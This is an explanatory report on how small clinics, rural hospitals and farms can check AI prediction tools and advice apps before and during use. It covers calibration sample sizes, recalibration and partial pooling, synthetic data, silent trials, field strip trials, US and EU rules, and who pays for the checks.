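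That model had two advantages that many tools lack. About 43 percent of the patients deteriorated, so events were plentiful, and the predicted risks covered a wide range. When most patients have similar predicted risks, a slope is hard to estimate, just as the tilt of a line is hard to judge from points that are close together. Scores that rank patients weakly, such as LACE+, tend to have this problem. Rare outcomes also require large samples. For a model of mechanical heart valve failure, which affected 1.8 percent of patients, the 2021 paper calculates that 9,835 patients are needed.

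These numbers all apply to measuring how well a model performs. The 2024 paper does not focus on the sample size needed to revise or update a model, which is what the Tennessee hospitals were doing. A sample can be too small to prove that a tool is well calibrated but large enough to improve one that is badly wrong. The rural hospitals had too little data to measure calibration precisely, but their records may still have been useful.

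### What 900 patients can show

Suppose a clinic has followed 900 patients and 45 of them had the outcome that the tool predicts. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted events is √(0.95 ÷ 45), or 0.145. The clinic's conclusion depends on how many events the tool predicted.

| Events predicted | Events observed | Ratio | 95% interval | What the clinic can conclude |
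|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 | No sign of an error, but a moderate one is possible |
| 54 | 45 | 0.83 | 0.63 to 1.11 | The tool may overstate risk, or this may be chance |
| 90 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.66 | The tool overstates risk |

The clinic can therefore detect a tool that estimates its patients' risks at double their true level, but it can't reliably detect one that overstates them by a fifth. A ratio of 1 can also hide errors that cancel out, such as estimates that are too high for younger patients and too low for older ones.

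The slope would help reveal errors like these, but 900 patients are too few to estimate it well. If the tool has an AUROC of 0.70 and a true slope of 1, Riley and colleagues' formulas imply that the clinic's estimate could plausibly fall between 0.58 and 1.42. An estimate of 0.63, the slope in Innsbruck, could therefore be due to chance. The clinic would need about 3,900 patients to estimate the slope to within 0.2, and about 15,700 to estimate it to within 0.1.

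Many tools give an answer rather than a probability, so a site can only count mistakes. If it finds none, it can use the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of answers checked to give a rough upper limit for the true error rate. After 60 correct answers in a row, the limit is 3 ÷ 60, or 5 percent. A tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time would still answer all 60 questions correctly in about one of every 22 such checks. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, the site would need 300 correct answers in a row.

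### Matching the correction to the records

The simplest correction re-estimates only the model's intercept, which shifts the average predicted risk by multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor. The next simplest, which Brown and colleagues used, also adjusts the slope, which pulls extreme risks towards the middle or spreads them out. Both corrections use only the tool's predicted risks and the outcomes, so a clinic can apply them to software whose workings it can't see. A full refit re-estimates the weight of every input, which requires access to the model and, as Van Calster and colleagues note, a relatively large sample.

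*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) compared these corrections on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The researchers developed the model on US patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8 percent died. Among patients from 2010 to 2015, only 13.2 percent died, so the original model overstated the risk. The researchers updated it every three months and tested each version on the next three months' patients. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths.

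| Correction | Numbers estimated | Calibration slope, using one quarter's patients | Calibration slope, using eight quarters' patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Shift the average | 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Shift the average and adjust the slope | 2 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Refit the model | 15 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

With one quarter's data, the two simple corrections lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113, mainly by bringing the predicted risks down to the right general level. Refitting left the score at 0.118 and made the predicted risks far too extreme. With eight quarters, or about 3,600 patients, refitting only caught up with the simple corrections on the Brier score.

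Using a statistical test to choose the correction did not solve the problem. With one quarter's data, the test selected a full refit in five of 12 updates, and the slope was 0.12. A small site would do better to choose a simple correction in advance. It may also be able to use several years of records, since older data improved the slope here without harming the simple corrections. That would be riskier at a hospital whose patients or practices had recently changed.

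Even a simple correction can make predictions worse if the sample is very small. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known, so the error in each prediction could be measured. In one scenario, where 10 percent of patients had the outcome, a model's predicted risks were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Adjusting the intercept and slope using data from 100 patients raised the average error to 3.5 points. The model had been trained on the same population, so the adjustment had little to correct and mostly added noise.

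The results were different on real data where the outcome was much more or less common than in the development data. In a sepsis dataset, the predicted outcome occurred in 4.9 percent of the original patients and 19 percent of the new ones. Adjusting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients reduced the average error from 12–14 points to about 3, while adjusting on 100 helped less. But in the simulations, adjusting on 500 patients made predictions slightly worse if the model had been developed on 3,000 patients from the same population. A clinic should therefore have some evidence of a sizeable error before it corrects a model.

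Flexible corrections need even more data. Isotonic regression, which can fit any calibration curve that never falls, did worst in Ebrahim's simulations with both 100 and 500 patients. Passing a statistical test after recalibration was also weak evidence of success. Of the models that failed a first calibration test, were recalibrated and then passed a second, only about half were adequately calibrated.

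A clinic might try to avoid these problems by building its own model with a tabular foundation model, a neural network that has already learned from millions of simulated tables and needs no fitting. Ebrahim compared three of them with a form of logistic regression designed for small samples. The foundation models were clearly better calibrated mainly in the smallest samples, such as 200 patients with an event rate of 3 percent. At that event rate, no method was acceptably calibrated more than half the time, even with 3,000 patients.

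### Moving part of the way

A clinic that doubts both the shared model and its own small sample doesn't have to choose between them. In partial pooling, it moves part of the way from the shared model towards its own results. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of ways to borrow data for clinical trials, describes the general method as pulling each source's estimate towards a common mean. How strong the pull is depends on how much the sources really differ. For a clinic's ratio of observed to predicted events, the calculation is

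share of the way to the local figure = τ² ÷ (τ² + standard error²)

where τ is the between-site spread, meaning the standard deviation of the true ratios across sites, again on the log scale. If τ is 0.3 and the model is right on average, about two thirds of sites have a true ratio between 0.74 and 1.35. For the clinic with 45 events, the share is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.021), or 81 percent.

Suppose the tool predicted 60 events at the clinic and 45 occurred, a ratio of 0.75. If the clinic took that ratio at face value, it would multiply every predicted risk by 0.75, which is a reasonable shortcut when risks are low. With partial pooling, it would multiply them by 0.79. The table shows how the correction changes with the number of patients when the ratio and event rate stay the same.

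| Patients | Events predicted | Events observed | Share of the way | Multiply risks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8 | 6 | 36% | 0.90 |
| 300 | 20 | 15 | 59% | 0.84 |
| 900 | 60 | 45 | 81% | 0.79 |
| 3,600 | 240 | 180 | 94% | 0.76 |

The same method works for a farm. Suppose a yield forecast has been 0.5 tonnes per hectare too high on average over four seasons, and its error typically varies by 0.6 tonnes from one season to the next. The standard error of the average is 0.6 ÷ √4, or 0.3 tonnes. If the forecast's true average error also varies by 0.3 tonnes between farms, the farmer should correct for half of the observed average error and lower the next forecast by 0.25 tonnes per hectare.

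A single site can't measure the between-site spread, τ, so the figure has to come from tests at many sites. If τ were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the clinic with 45 events would move only 32 percent of the way. Slopes also vary between places. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a breast cancer model tested in eight countries, where the results implied that its slope in a new country could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.58. A developer that has tested a tool at a dozen hospitals could publish the spread for its customers to use.

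Partial pooling works least well for a site that is both tiny and very unusual. If a tool predicts twice the true risk at a clinic with 120 patients, it might predict 12 events where six occur. The clinic would multiply the predicted risks by 0.78 when the right figure is 0.5, leaving them still more than 50 percent too high. One version of the method reduces this problem by first grouping similar sources and pooling only within each group. A remote hospital would borrow information from other remote hospitals rather than from city hospitals, but somebody would need enough data to identify the groups.

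A small site can borrow from a larger one without the two sharing patients' records. *RECaST-Surv* (2026) builds on RECaST, an earlier method that adapts a model from a large dataset to a small one using only the original model's parameters, such as the weight it gives each input. This avoids some of the legal and practical difficulties of moving records between hospitals.

### Can synthetic records fill the gap?

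Another proposal is to train software on a hospital's real patient records and have it generate as many artificial records as the sample-size formula requires. The artificial records can look realistic, but they contain no information about the hospital's patients that wasn't already in the real ones.

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove this for Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity such as a clinic's true event rate. If X is the real sample, S the synthetic one and θ the unknown quantity, then

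information about θ in X and S together = information about θ in X alone

The generator produces S using only X. Once X is known, the chance of any particular synthetic record is the same whatever the value of θ, so the record provides no further evidence about θ. Oversampling is a simple case of this.

Treating the extra records as real patients also creates false precision. If the clinic with 900 patients copied every record 17 times, it would have 15,300 records and 765 events, about as many records as the Tennessee hospitals needed. The ratio of observed to predicted events would still be 1, but the calculated interval would narrow from 0.75–1.33 to 0.93–1.07, even though the copies added no information. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which treating synthetic data as real led to far too many false-positive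 findings, even when the estimates were unbiased.

Synthetic data can still help if the generator adds information from outside the site's own records. Dale and colleagues give the example of rotating photographs to train an image model to recognize an object whichever way up it is. A generator trained on several hospitals' patients can likewise add patterns from the other hospitals' data. This is another form of borrowing, with the same risk that the other hospitals are too different.

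Brown and colleagues tested several generators in a simulation with intensive-care data from the eICU database. They trained a model to predict deaths at a main site, then recalibrated it for smaller sites in the same region. In one version, they merged hospitals of similar size to form each site. The table gives results for the group with the fewest patients in two regions. The score, √(intercept² + (slope − 1)²), combines the errors in the calibration intercept and slope, so 0 is perfect.

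| Data used for recalibration | South (3,242 local patients) | Northeast (1,158 local patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Main site's patients | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| All sites' patients | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Local patients | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Local patients, oversampled | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Synthetic patients, best of three generators trained on all sites | 0.39 | 0.53 |

Recalibrating on local patients helped in the Northeast, where the main site's correction was far off, but made calibration much worse in the South, where that correction already worked well. Synthetic patients were not the best choice in either column, although Brown and colleagues report that a mixture of synthetic and copied records did best for the Northeast group.

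The paper's main results include 13 comparisons of this kind, some using randomly chosen hospitals with at least 500 training patients. Local patients alone gave the best calibration in six, all sites' patients in four and synthetic patients in three. In ten of the 13, oversampling gave slightly worse results than using each local patient once. It gave the same results in two and better results in one. This fits the theory, and suggests that oversampling's success at the larger rural hospital in Tennessee may have been luck. The generators also did better when trained on all sites' data than on one site's, as expected if the benefit comes from borrowing from other sites.

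To train a shared generator, small hospitals would have to send their patients' records to a larger hospital. Sending synthetic records instead would not automatically protect patients. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that a synthetic dataset accurate enough to answer many different questions can reveal information about the real people behind it. They add that if both sides already know which results they need, the hospital can share those results instead. To shift a tool's average prediction, each hospital would need to share only the number of events the tool predicted and the number that occurred.

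## What should a check before use consist of, and who carries it out?

A clinic should first check that a tool receives the right data and gives sensible answers on a few known cases, then run it on current patients with its output hidden. A farmer can test advice by treating one strip of a field differently. US hospitals that belong to larger systems check their tools far more often than independent hospitals. A federal rule that helps hospitals see how developers tested a tool ends on 28 December 2026.

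### A clinic's check, step by step

The cheapest steps come first, so that a clinic can reject a bad tool before spending months on it.

1. Compare the clinic with the places where somebody has tested the tool. Patients' ages, the base rate and the tests that staff can order matter most.
2. Follow the data for about ten patients from their charts into the tool. Units are a common trap. Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, comes out 88 times as large in micromoles per litre as in milligrams per decilitre.
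3. Run past cases with known outcomes through the tool, including some patients who did not have the condition.
4. Run a silent trial on live cases.
5. Set the threshold using the scores from the silent trial.
6. Write down what would make the clinic stop using the tool, and who can switch it off.
7. Start using the tool, and keep checking it.

The first step often shows that nobody has tested the tool anywhere else. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung problems around surgery, and only nine tested a model at a different institution. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care* (Soin, Odonkor and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had built and tested most spine-care models in urban settings. In such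 cases, a clinic's own check may be the only evidence that applies to that clinic.

Checking a tool locally doesn't require a data scientist. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) sets out a minimum procedure for radiology departments that have none. Before use, staff collect a representative set of local scans and compare the tool's answers with a radiologist's, separately for each main scanner and type of care. Once the tool is in use, they count its alerts, record how often radiologists overrule it, and look into the disagreements. The suggested team is a radiologist, someone from IT, a medical physicist, a safety lead and a contact at the vendor. In a small clinic, the team might be one clinician and whoever looks after the records, with the vendor available by phone.

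Testing a tool is also legally simpler than changing it. Awais and Rehman say that regulators expect local testing, that adjusting a threshold may be allowed, depending on the product, and that retraining will almost always require the vendor's involvement and a regulator's review.

### What silent trials have found

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have a blockage that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidney images from 150 new patients, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked.

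The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model with the new cases added, and it scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial.

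A few cases with known diagnoses could have exposed this fault. In the original test, the model wrongly flagged 31 percent of kidneys without a blockage, so it had about a 0.3 percent chance of flagging five such kidneys in a row. But staff would have had to send the cases through the same route as live ones, because old images already stored as JPEGs would not have revealed the fault.

The silent trial also showed why the threshold should be set afterwards. Kwong and colleagues had chosen a threshold meant to catch 90 percent of blocked kidneys. After they fixed the file format, the model caught at least 98 percent, but it correctly cleared only 26 to 32 percent of the unblocked kidneys, compared with 69 percent in the original test. The model's ranking of kidneys, which the AUROC measures, had largely recovered, but the threshold was now too low. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC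 would have started using a tool that sent most unblocked kidneys for further investigation.

Silent trials can also reveal mistakes in the original study. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models inside Stanford's health records, gives the example of developers who exclude patients for reasons known only after the prediction. A team might, for instance, drop everyone who later moved to another hospital. With live cases, nobody knows yet who will move, so the tool also has to score the kind of patients who were left out of its testing.

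Somebody has to ask a chatbot a question, so it can't run silently in the background. Singapore General Hospital worked around this when testing a chatbot that advises on preparing patients for surgery. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) reports that five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual, and only then typed in their questions and recorded whether the chatbot agreed. A small clinic could copy this at almost no cost, though staff who already know the answer may phrase their questions in a way that leads the chatbot to it.

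Published silent trials are still few and inconsistent. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says the review's researchers found huge variation in methods and measures, and a lack of clear guidelines. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that silent trials lasted from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months, among groups that had introduced models to warn of deteriorating hospital patients.

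In 4.4 months, a critical access hospital with 250 admissions a year would see about 90 inpatients, and an outcome that affects one in ten would occur in perhaps nine of them. These numbers are too small to judge calibration, but large enough to find a broken data feed and learn how many alerts nurses would get. Those are the main reasons for a hospital this small to run a silent trial.

The clinic should also ask about ethics review before it starts the check. The Singapore hospital's research office decided that the hospital's test didn't need one. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that silent trials in the US typically qualify for a faster review, but that the reviewers must decide whether the tool is a medical device.

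### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule written before use makes it harder for staff to explain away a tool's mistakes once they have grown used to it. Suppose a vendor's tests suggest that one alert in five will be correct. The clinic could decide to switch the tool off if two or fewer of the first 30 alerts are correct. If the tool is as good as promised, the chance of this is only 4 percent. If just one alert in 20 is correct, the chance is 81 percent. A quicker rule, such as stopping if none of the first 15 alerts is correct, would catch the worse tool only 46 percent of the time.

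Staff should stop using a tool the first time certain events occur. Examples are a serious injury that followed its advice, a day when laboratory results failed to reach it, and a software update that the vendor didn't announce. After any update, staff can rerun the known cases from step 3 to see whether the answers have changed.

Monitoring results are harder to interpret than those of a silent trial because the tool now affects outcomes. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients would have become seriously ill, and prompt treatment prevents this in five of them. The records will show only 15 correct alerts, so the tool will seem less accurate even though it helped. This is another reason to measure its accuracy while its output is still hidden.

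A log of disagreements between the tool and the staff avoids part of this problem. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62 percent of requests, and human reviewers raised this to 84 percent. The reviewers may have made mistakes too, but with a gap that large, whoever runs the pilot knows where to look for errors.

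### Testing fertiliser advice on part of a field

Unlike a clinic, a farm can compare two treatments on strips of the same field in the same week. The early steps are much the same for both. The farmer checks whether the trials behind the tool took place on similar soil, and whether the app has the right location, plot size and units, since 100 kg per acre is nearly 250 kg per hectare. The farmer should also ask a chatbot a few questions that a local extension agent can answer, such as the usual seed rate, which ChatGPT got badly wrong for rice in Kano.

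The farmer then applies the recommended rate to most of the field, leaves one strip without nitrogen, and gives another strip more than the crop could need. The harvest might look like this.

| Strip | Nitrogen, kg per hectare | Yield, kg per hectare | Extra grain per extra kg of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0 | 1,800 | |
| Recommended rate | 80 | 3,000 | 15 kg |
| Nitrogen-rich | 160 | 3,100 | 1.25 kg |

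If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain, the recommended 80 kg paid for itself, but a further 80 kg would not have. The recommended rate may still be too high, because the last few kilograms of the 80 added less grain than the average of 15 kg per kilogram of nitrogen. A fourth strip at 50 kg would help show whether a lower rate is better.

The nitrogen-rich strip is also useful before harvest. If the rest of the field looks paler than the strip a few weeks after planting, the crop is probably short of nitrogen and the farmer can still add some. If there is no difference, the farmer can wait. This comparison measures how much nitrogen the soil is supplying in the current season, including the effect of any manure, whereas a tool can only estimate it.

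An untreated strip would lose little grain, about 30 kg in this example if it covered 5 percent of a half-hectare field.

To test advice on several nutrients, a farmer can use omission plots, the method behind Nutrient Expert. One small plot gets all the nutrients, and each of the others gets all but one.

| Plot | Yield, kg per hectare | Lost without the nutrient |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium | 3,000 | |
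| No nitrogen | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| No phosphorus | 2,800 | 200 |
| No potassium | 2,950 | 50 |

Nitrogen clearly matters on this farm. The losses for phosphorus and potassium are small enough to be due to chance. They also cover only one season, and soil can hold reserves of both nutrients that last for years. A farmer who stopped applying phosphorus because of this result might not see the damage until much later.

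Strips work for fertiliser, seed varieties and planting dates. They are less suitable for advice on pests and diseases, which can spread from an untreated strip to the rest of the field.

A yield forecast should instead be tested against past seasons. If the tool accepts old dates, the farmer can run it for those seasons and compare its forecasts with the farm's records. The seasons should be later than the tool's training data, as the teams testing monsoon forecasts had to ensure. The forecasts should also be more accurate than repeating the previous year's yield.

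Comparing seasons is a poor way to judge whether advice raised the harvest. Suppose a farm yields 2.0 tonnes per hectare one year and 2.6 the next, after the farmer starts using an app. If a strip farmed the old way yielded 2.5 tonnes per hectare in the second year, the app added only 0.1 tonnes of the 0.6-tonne increase, and the other 0.5 came from better rain.

### Why one strip or one season can mislead

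Two strips that receive the same treatment will still differ in yield, because one may be wetter or have had more manure. Suppose this difference is typically 300 kg per hectare. A gain of 300 kg in a single pair of strips then proves very little. Repeating the comparison, which agronomists call replication, and averaging the results reduces the typical error to 150 kg with four pairs and 100 kg with nine. The farmer should toss a coin to decide which strip in each pair gets the new rate, to avoid unintentionally favouring the better ground.

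More strips in the same year do nothing about the weather. If the real benefit of the advice varies by 400 kg from one season to the next, the error in the estimated long-run benefit is

typical error = √(400² ÷ seasons + 300² ÷ total pairs)

| Seasons | Pairs per season | Total pairs | Typical error, kg per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 427 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 407 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 250 |
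| 4 | 4 | 16 | 214 |

One pair a year for four years is therefore much more informative than 16 pairs in a single year. It also uses a quarter as much land in total, but the farmer has to wait four years for the result.

Neighbours can shorten part of the check by pooling their results. If 12 farms in a valley each set up one pair of strips, no farmer gives up more than one strip. If the true benefit varies by 200 kg between farms, the typical error in the valley's average for that season is √(300² + 200²) ÷ √12, or about 104 kg. But a drought would affect all 12 farms at once, so the group would still need several seasons, or partners in districts with different rainfall.

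The average may also be wrong for any one farmer. A farmer whose fields get a lot of manure would do better to compare results with other livestock farmers than with the whole valley. An extension agent could organise the comparison by giving everyone the same instructions and collecting the weights at harvest, which takes far less time than advising 12 farmers separately.

### Who checks hospital tools now

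In its 2024 survey, ASTP asked US hospitals what share of their predictive models had been evaluated on their own or their health system's data. The figures below cover hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Hospitals | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Evaluated or monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
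| All others | 74% | 60% | 61% |

These numbers look low beside the same report's headline figure, that 82 percent of hospitals tested their models for accuracy. That figure combines the 71 percent that had tested all or most of their models with the 11 percent that had tested only some or a few. Another 15 percent said they didn't know. ASTP doesn't label its breakdown by type of hospital, but the figures in it average about 71 percent, so they almost certainly count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

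The gap between independent hospitals and system members is partly due to how the question was worded. A small hospital in a large system could truthfully answer yes if the system had tested the model at its main campus but not on the small hospital's own patients. The 76 percent for system members is therefore probably too high as a measure of local validation. The 41 percent for independent hospitals is a better measure because they have no sister hospital to rely on.

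In 74 percent of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating models, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. A critical access hospital with two inpatients on an average day is unlikely to have a committee for predictive models, which is one reason to look at what the law requires of developers.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Since January 2025, developers of certified US health record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it, how well it performs and what its known limits are. The duty applies whatever the tool's purpose or level of risk, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers must also manage these tools' risks.

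Both duties are about to end. The office that set them, which has gone back to its old name of ONC, issued a rule called HTI-5 in October 2026. ONC had first proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes 14 and revises seven. It still drops the disclosure and risk management requirements. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. Both duties apply until then, and a small hospital would be wise to save a copy of what its software discloses now.

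ONC argued for removing the disclosures on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the rule's expected savings at $1.55 billion. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the disclosures. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software, not clinicians at the bedside.

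That reply is convincing, because somebody needs these facts once, before buying. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system can insist on this, but an independent hospital with 25 beds has much less bargaining power, so the change will probably hurt it most.

Many decision-support tools don't go through FDA review, and the FDA doesn't test the ones it does review at each hospital that buys them. Under its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software, a tool generally falls outside the rules for medical devices if it advises a health professional, doesn't analyse images or signals, and lets the professional review the basis for its advice. Software that reads X-rays is therefore a device, but many tools inside the health record are not.

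In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance that comes closer to what a small site needs. It advises but does not require hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, consider whether it suits their own patients, and monitor it in use.

The EU's AI Act will go further on data by requiring developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and reflective of the geographical and practical setting in which people will use the system. That could help an atypical clinic if the developer had clinics like it in mind. Lawmakers have postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August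 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

None of these rules covers farm advice. The US disclosures apply to health records, and the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include recommending fertiliser or planting dates. A company can sell a fertiliser app without telling anyone where it ran its trials. Governments and charities that pay for such services could demand this information as a condition of funding, and they may be the only buyers large enough to get it.

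### Who could pay for the checks

Much of the cost of a check is the same however many sites take part. Suppose it costs $60,000 to design a test and write its software, and $5,000 to run it at each hospital. One hospital alone would pay $65,000. If 20 hospitals split the design and software cost equally, each would pay $8,000 in total. Most ways of paying for checks are attempts to share that design and software cost.

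| Who pays | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Knows the tool and has results from other customers | Gains from a good result |
| Hospital network | Can test at the small hospital itself | No help to independent hospitals |
| Shared testing service | Can compare similar sites across many owners | Needs members and a common format for data |
| Extension service | Already works with farmers | Has very few agents |
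| Government | Can reach sites that nobody else will pay for | May fund the tools and forget the testing |

Parts of a shared service already exist for radiology. Awais and Rehman describe two from the American College of Radiology, one that lets hospitals evaluate models on their own images and another that collects results from tools in use. A registry like the second could also show how much results vary between sites, which a small hospital needs to know for partial pooling.

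Public money is available in the US, at least for now, through the $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program, but Zionts and Tahir report that it is unclear how well states will track and share the results of the technology they buy. Just 0.1 percent of the programme would be $50 million, or about $36,000 for each of the 1,388 critical access hospitals. At the invented price of $8,000 per shared check, that would pay for four checks per hospital. A state that buys a tool for 30 hospitals could also run one silent trial across all of them before any of them starts using it live.

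Test strips are cheap for farms, and the main cost is organising them. A vendor could offer to pay for the grain lost on the strips, which would be a small expense for a company confident in its advice, but someone other than the vendor should weigh the harvest.

### Could compulsory checks keep useful tools from small sites?

Some researchers want to make checks compulsory. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap. McCradden, who leads a project writing guidance on silent trials, told mivision that the team would ultimately like these trials to be a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine.

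The objection to a check before use is that the sites least able to run one are often those with the most to gain from the tool. A city hospital that waits six months for a silent trial still has its specialists. A clinic with no radiologist has nobody to read its X-rays in the meantime, and if it can't afford the trial, it will never get the tool.

Whether a compulsory check does more good than harm depends largely on how many sites the tool doesn't suit. Suppose a tool helps four patients a year at a clinic it suits and harms six a year at a clinic it doesn't. Suppose also that a check always gives the right answer but takes six months, during which nobody uses the tool. The table shows the number of patients helped minus the number harmed over three years, averaged across clinics.

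| Clinics the tool doesn't suit | No check | Six-month check | Check required, but clinic can't afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

If the tool suits nearly everyone, waiting for a check does more harm than it prevents. If it fails at one clinic in five, the check is clearly worthwhile. But in every row of the table, requiring a check that nobody pays for is worse than requiring none. On these numbers, the objection holds for unfunded checks but only sometimes for funded ones.

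If a shorter check of one month were enough to find the unsuitable clinics, checking would be better whenever the tool failed at more than about 2 percent of clinics. A month-long check won't reveal subtle miscalibration, but it should allow enough time to trace some inputs, run known cases and count alerts. In Toronto, that kind of test would have caught the worst failure. The amount of testing required could also depend on what happens when the tool is wrong. An alert that prompts a nurse to take another look needs less testing than a score that sends patients home.

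A regulator could also place the duty on the vendor or the network instead of the clinic. The vendor would have to show results from a few sites like the buyer's, and the clinic would do only the first three steps itself. If no such sites exist for an unusual clinic, it could volunteer to be the first, with the vendor paying for the silent trial. The next clinic like it could then use those results.
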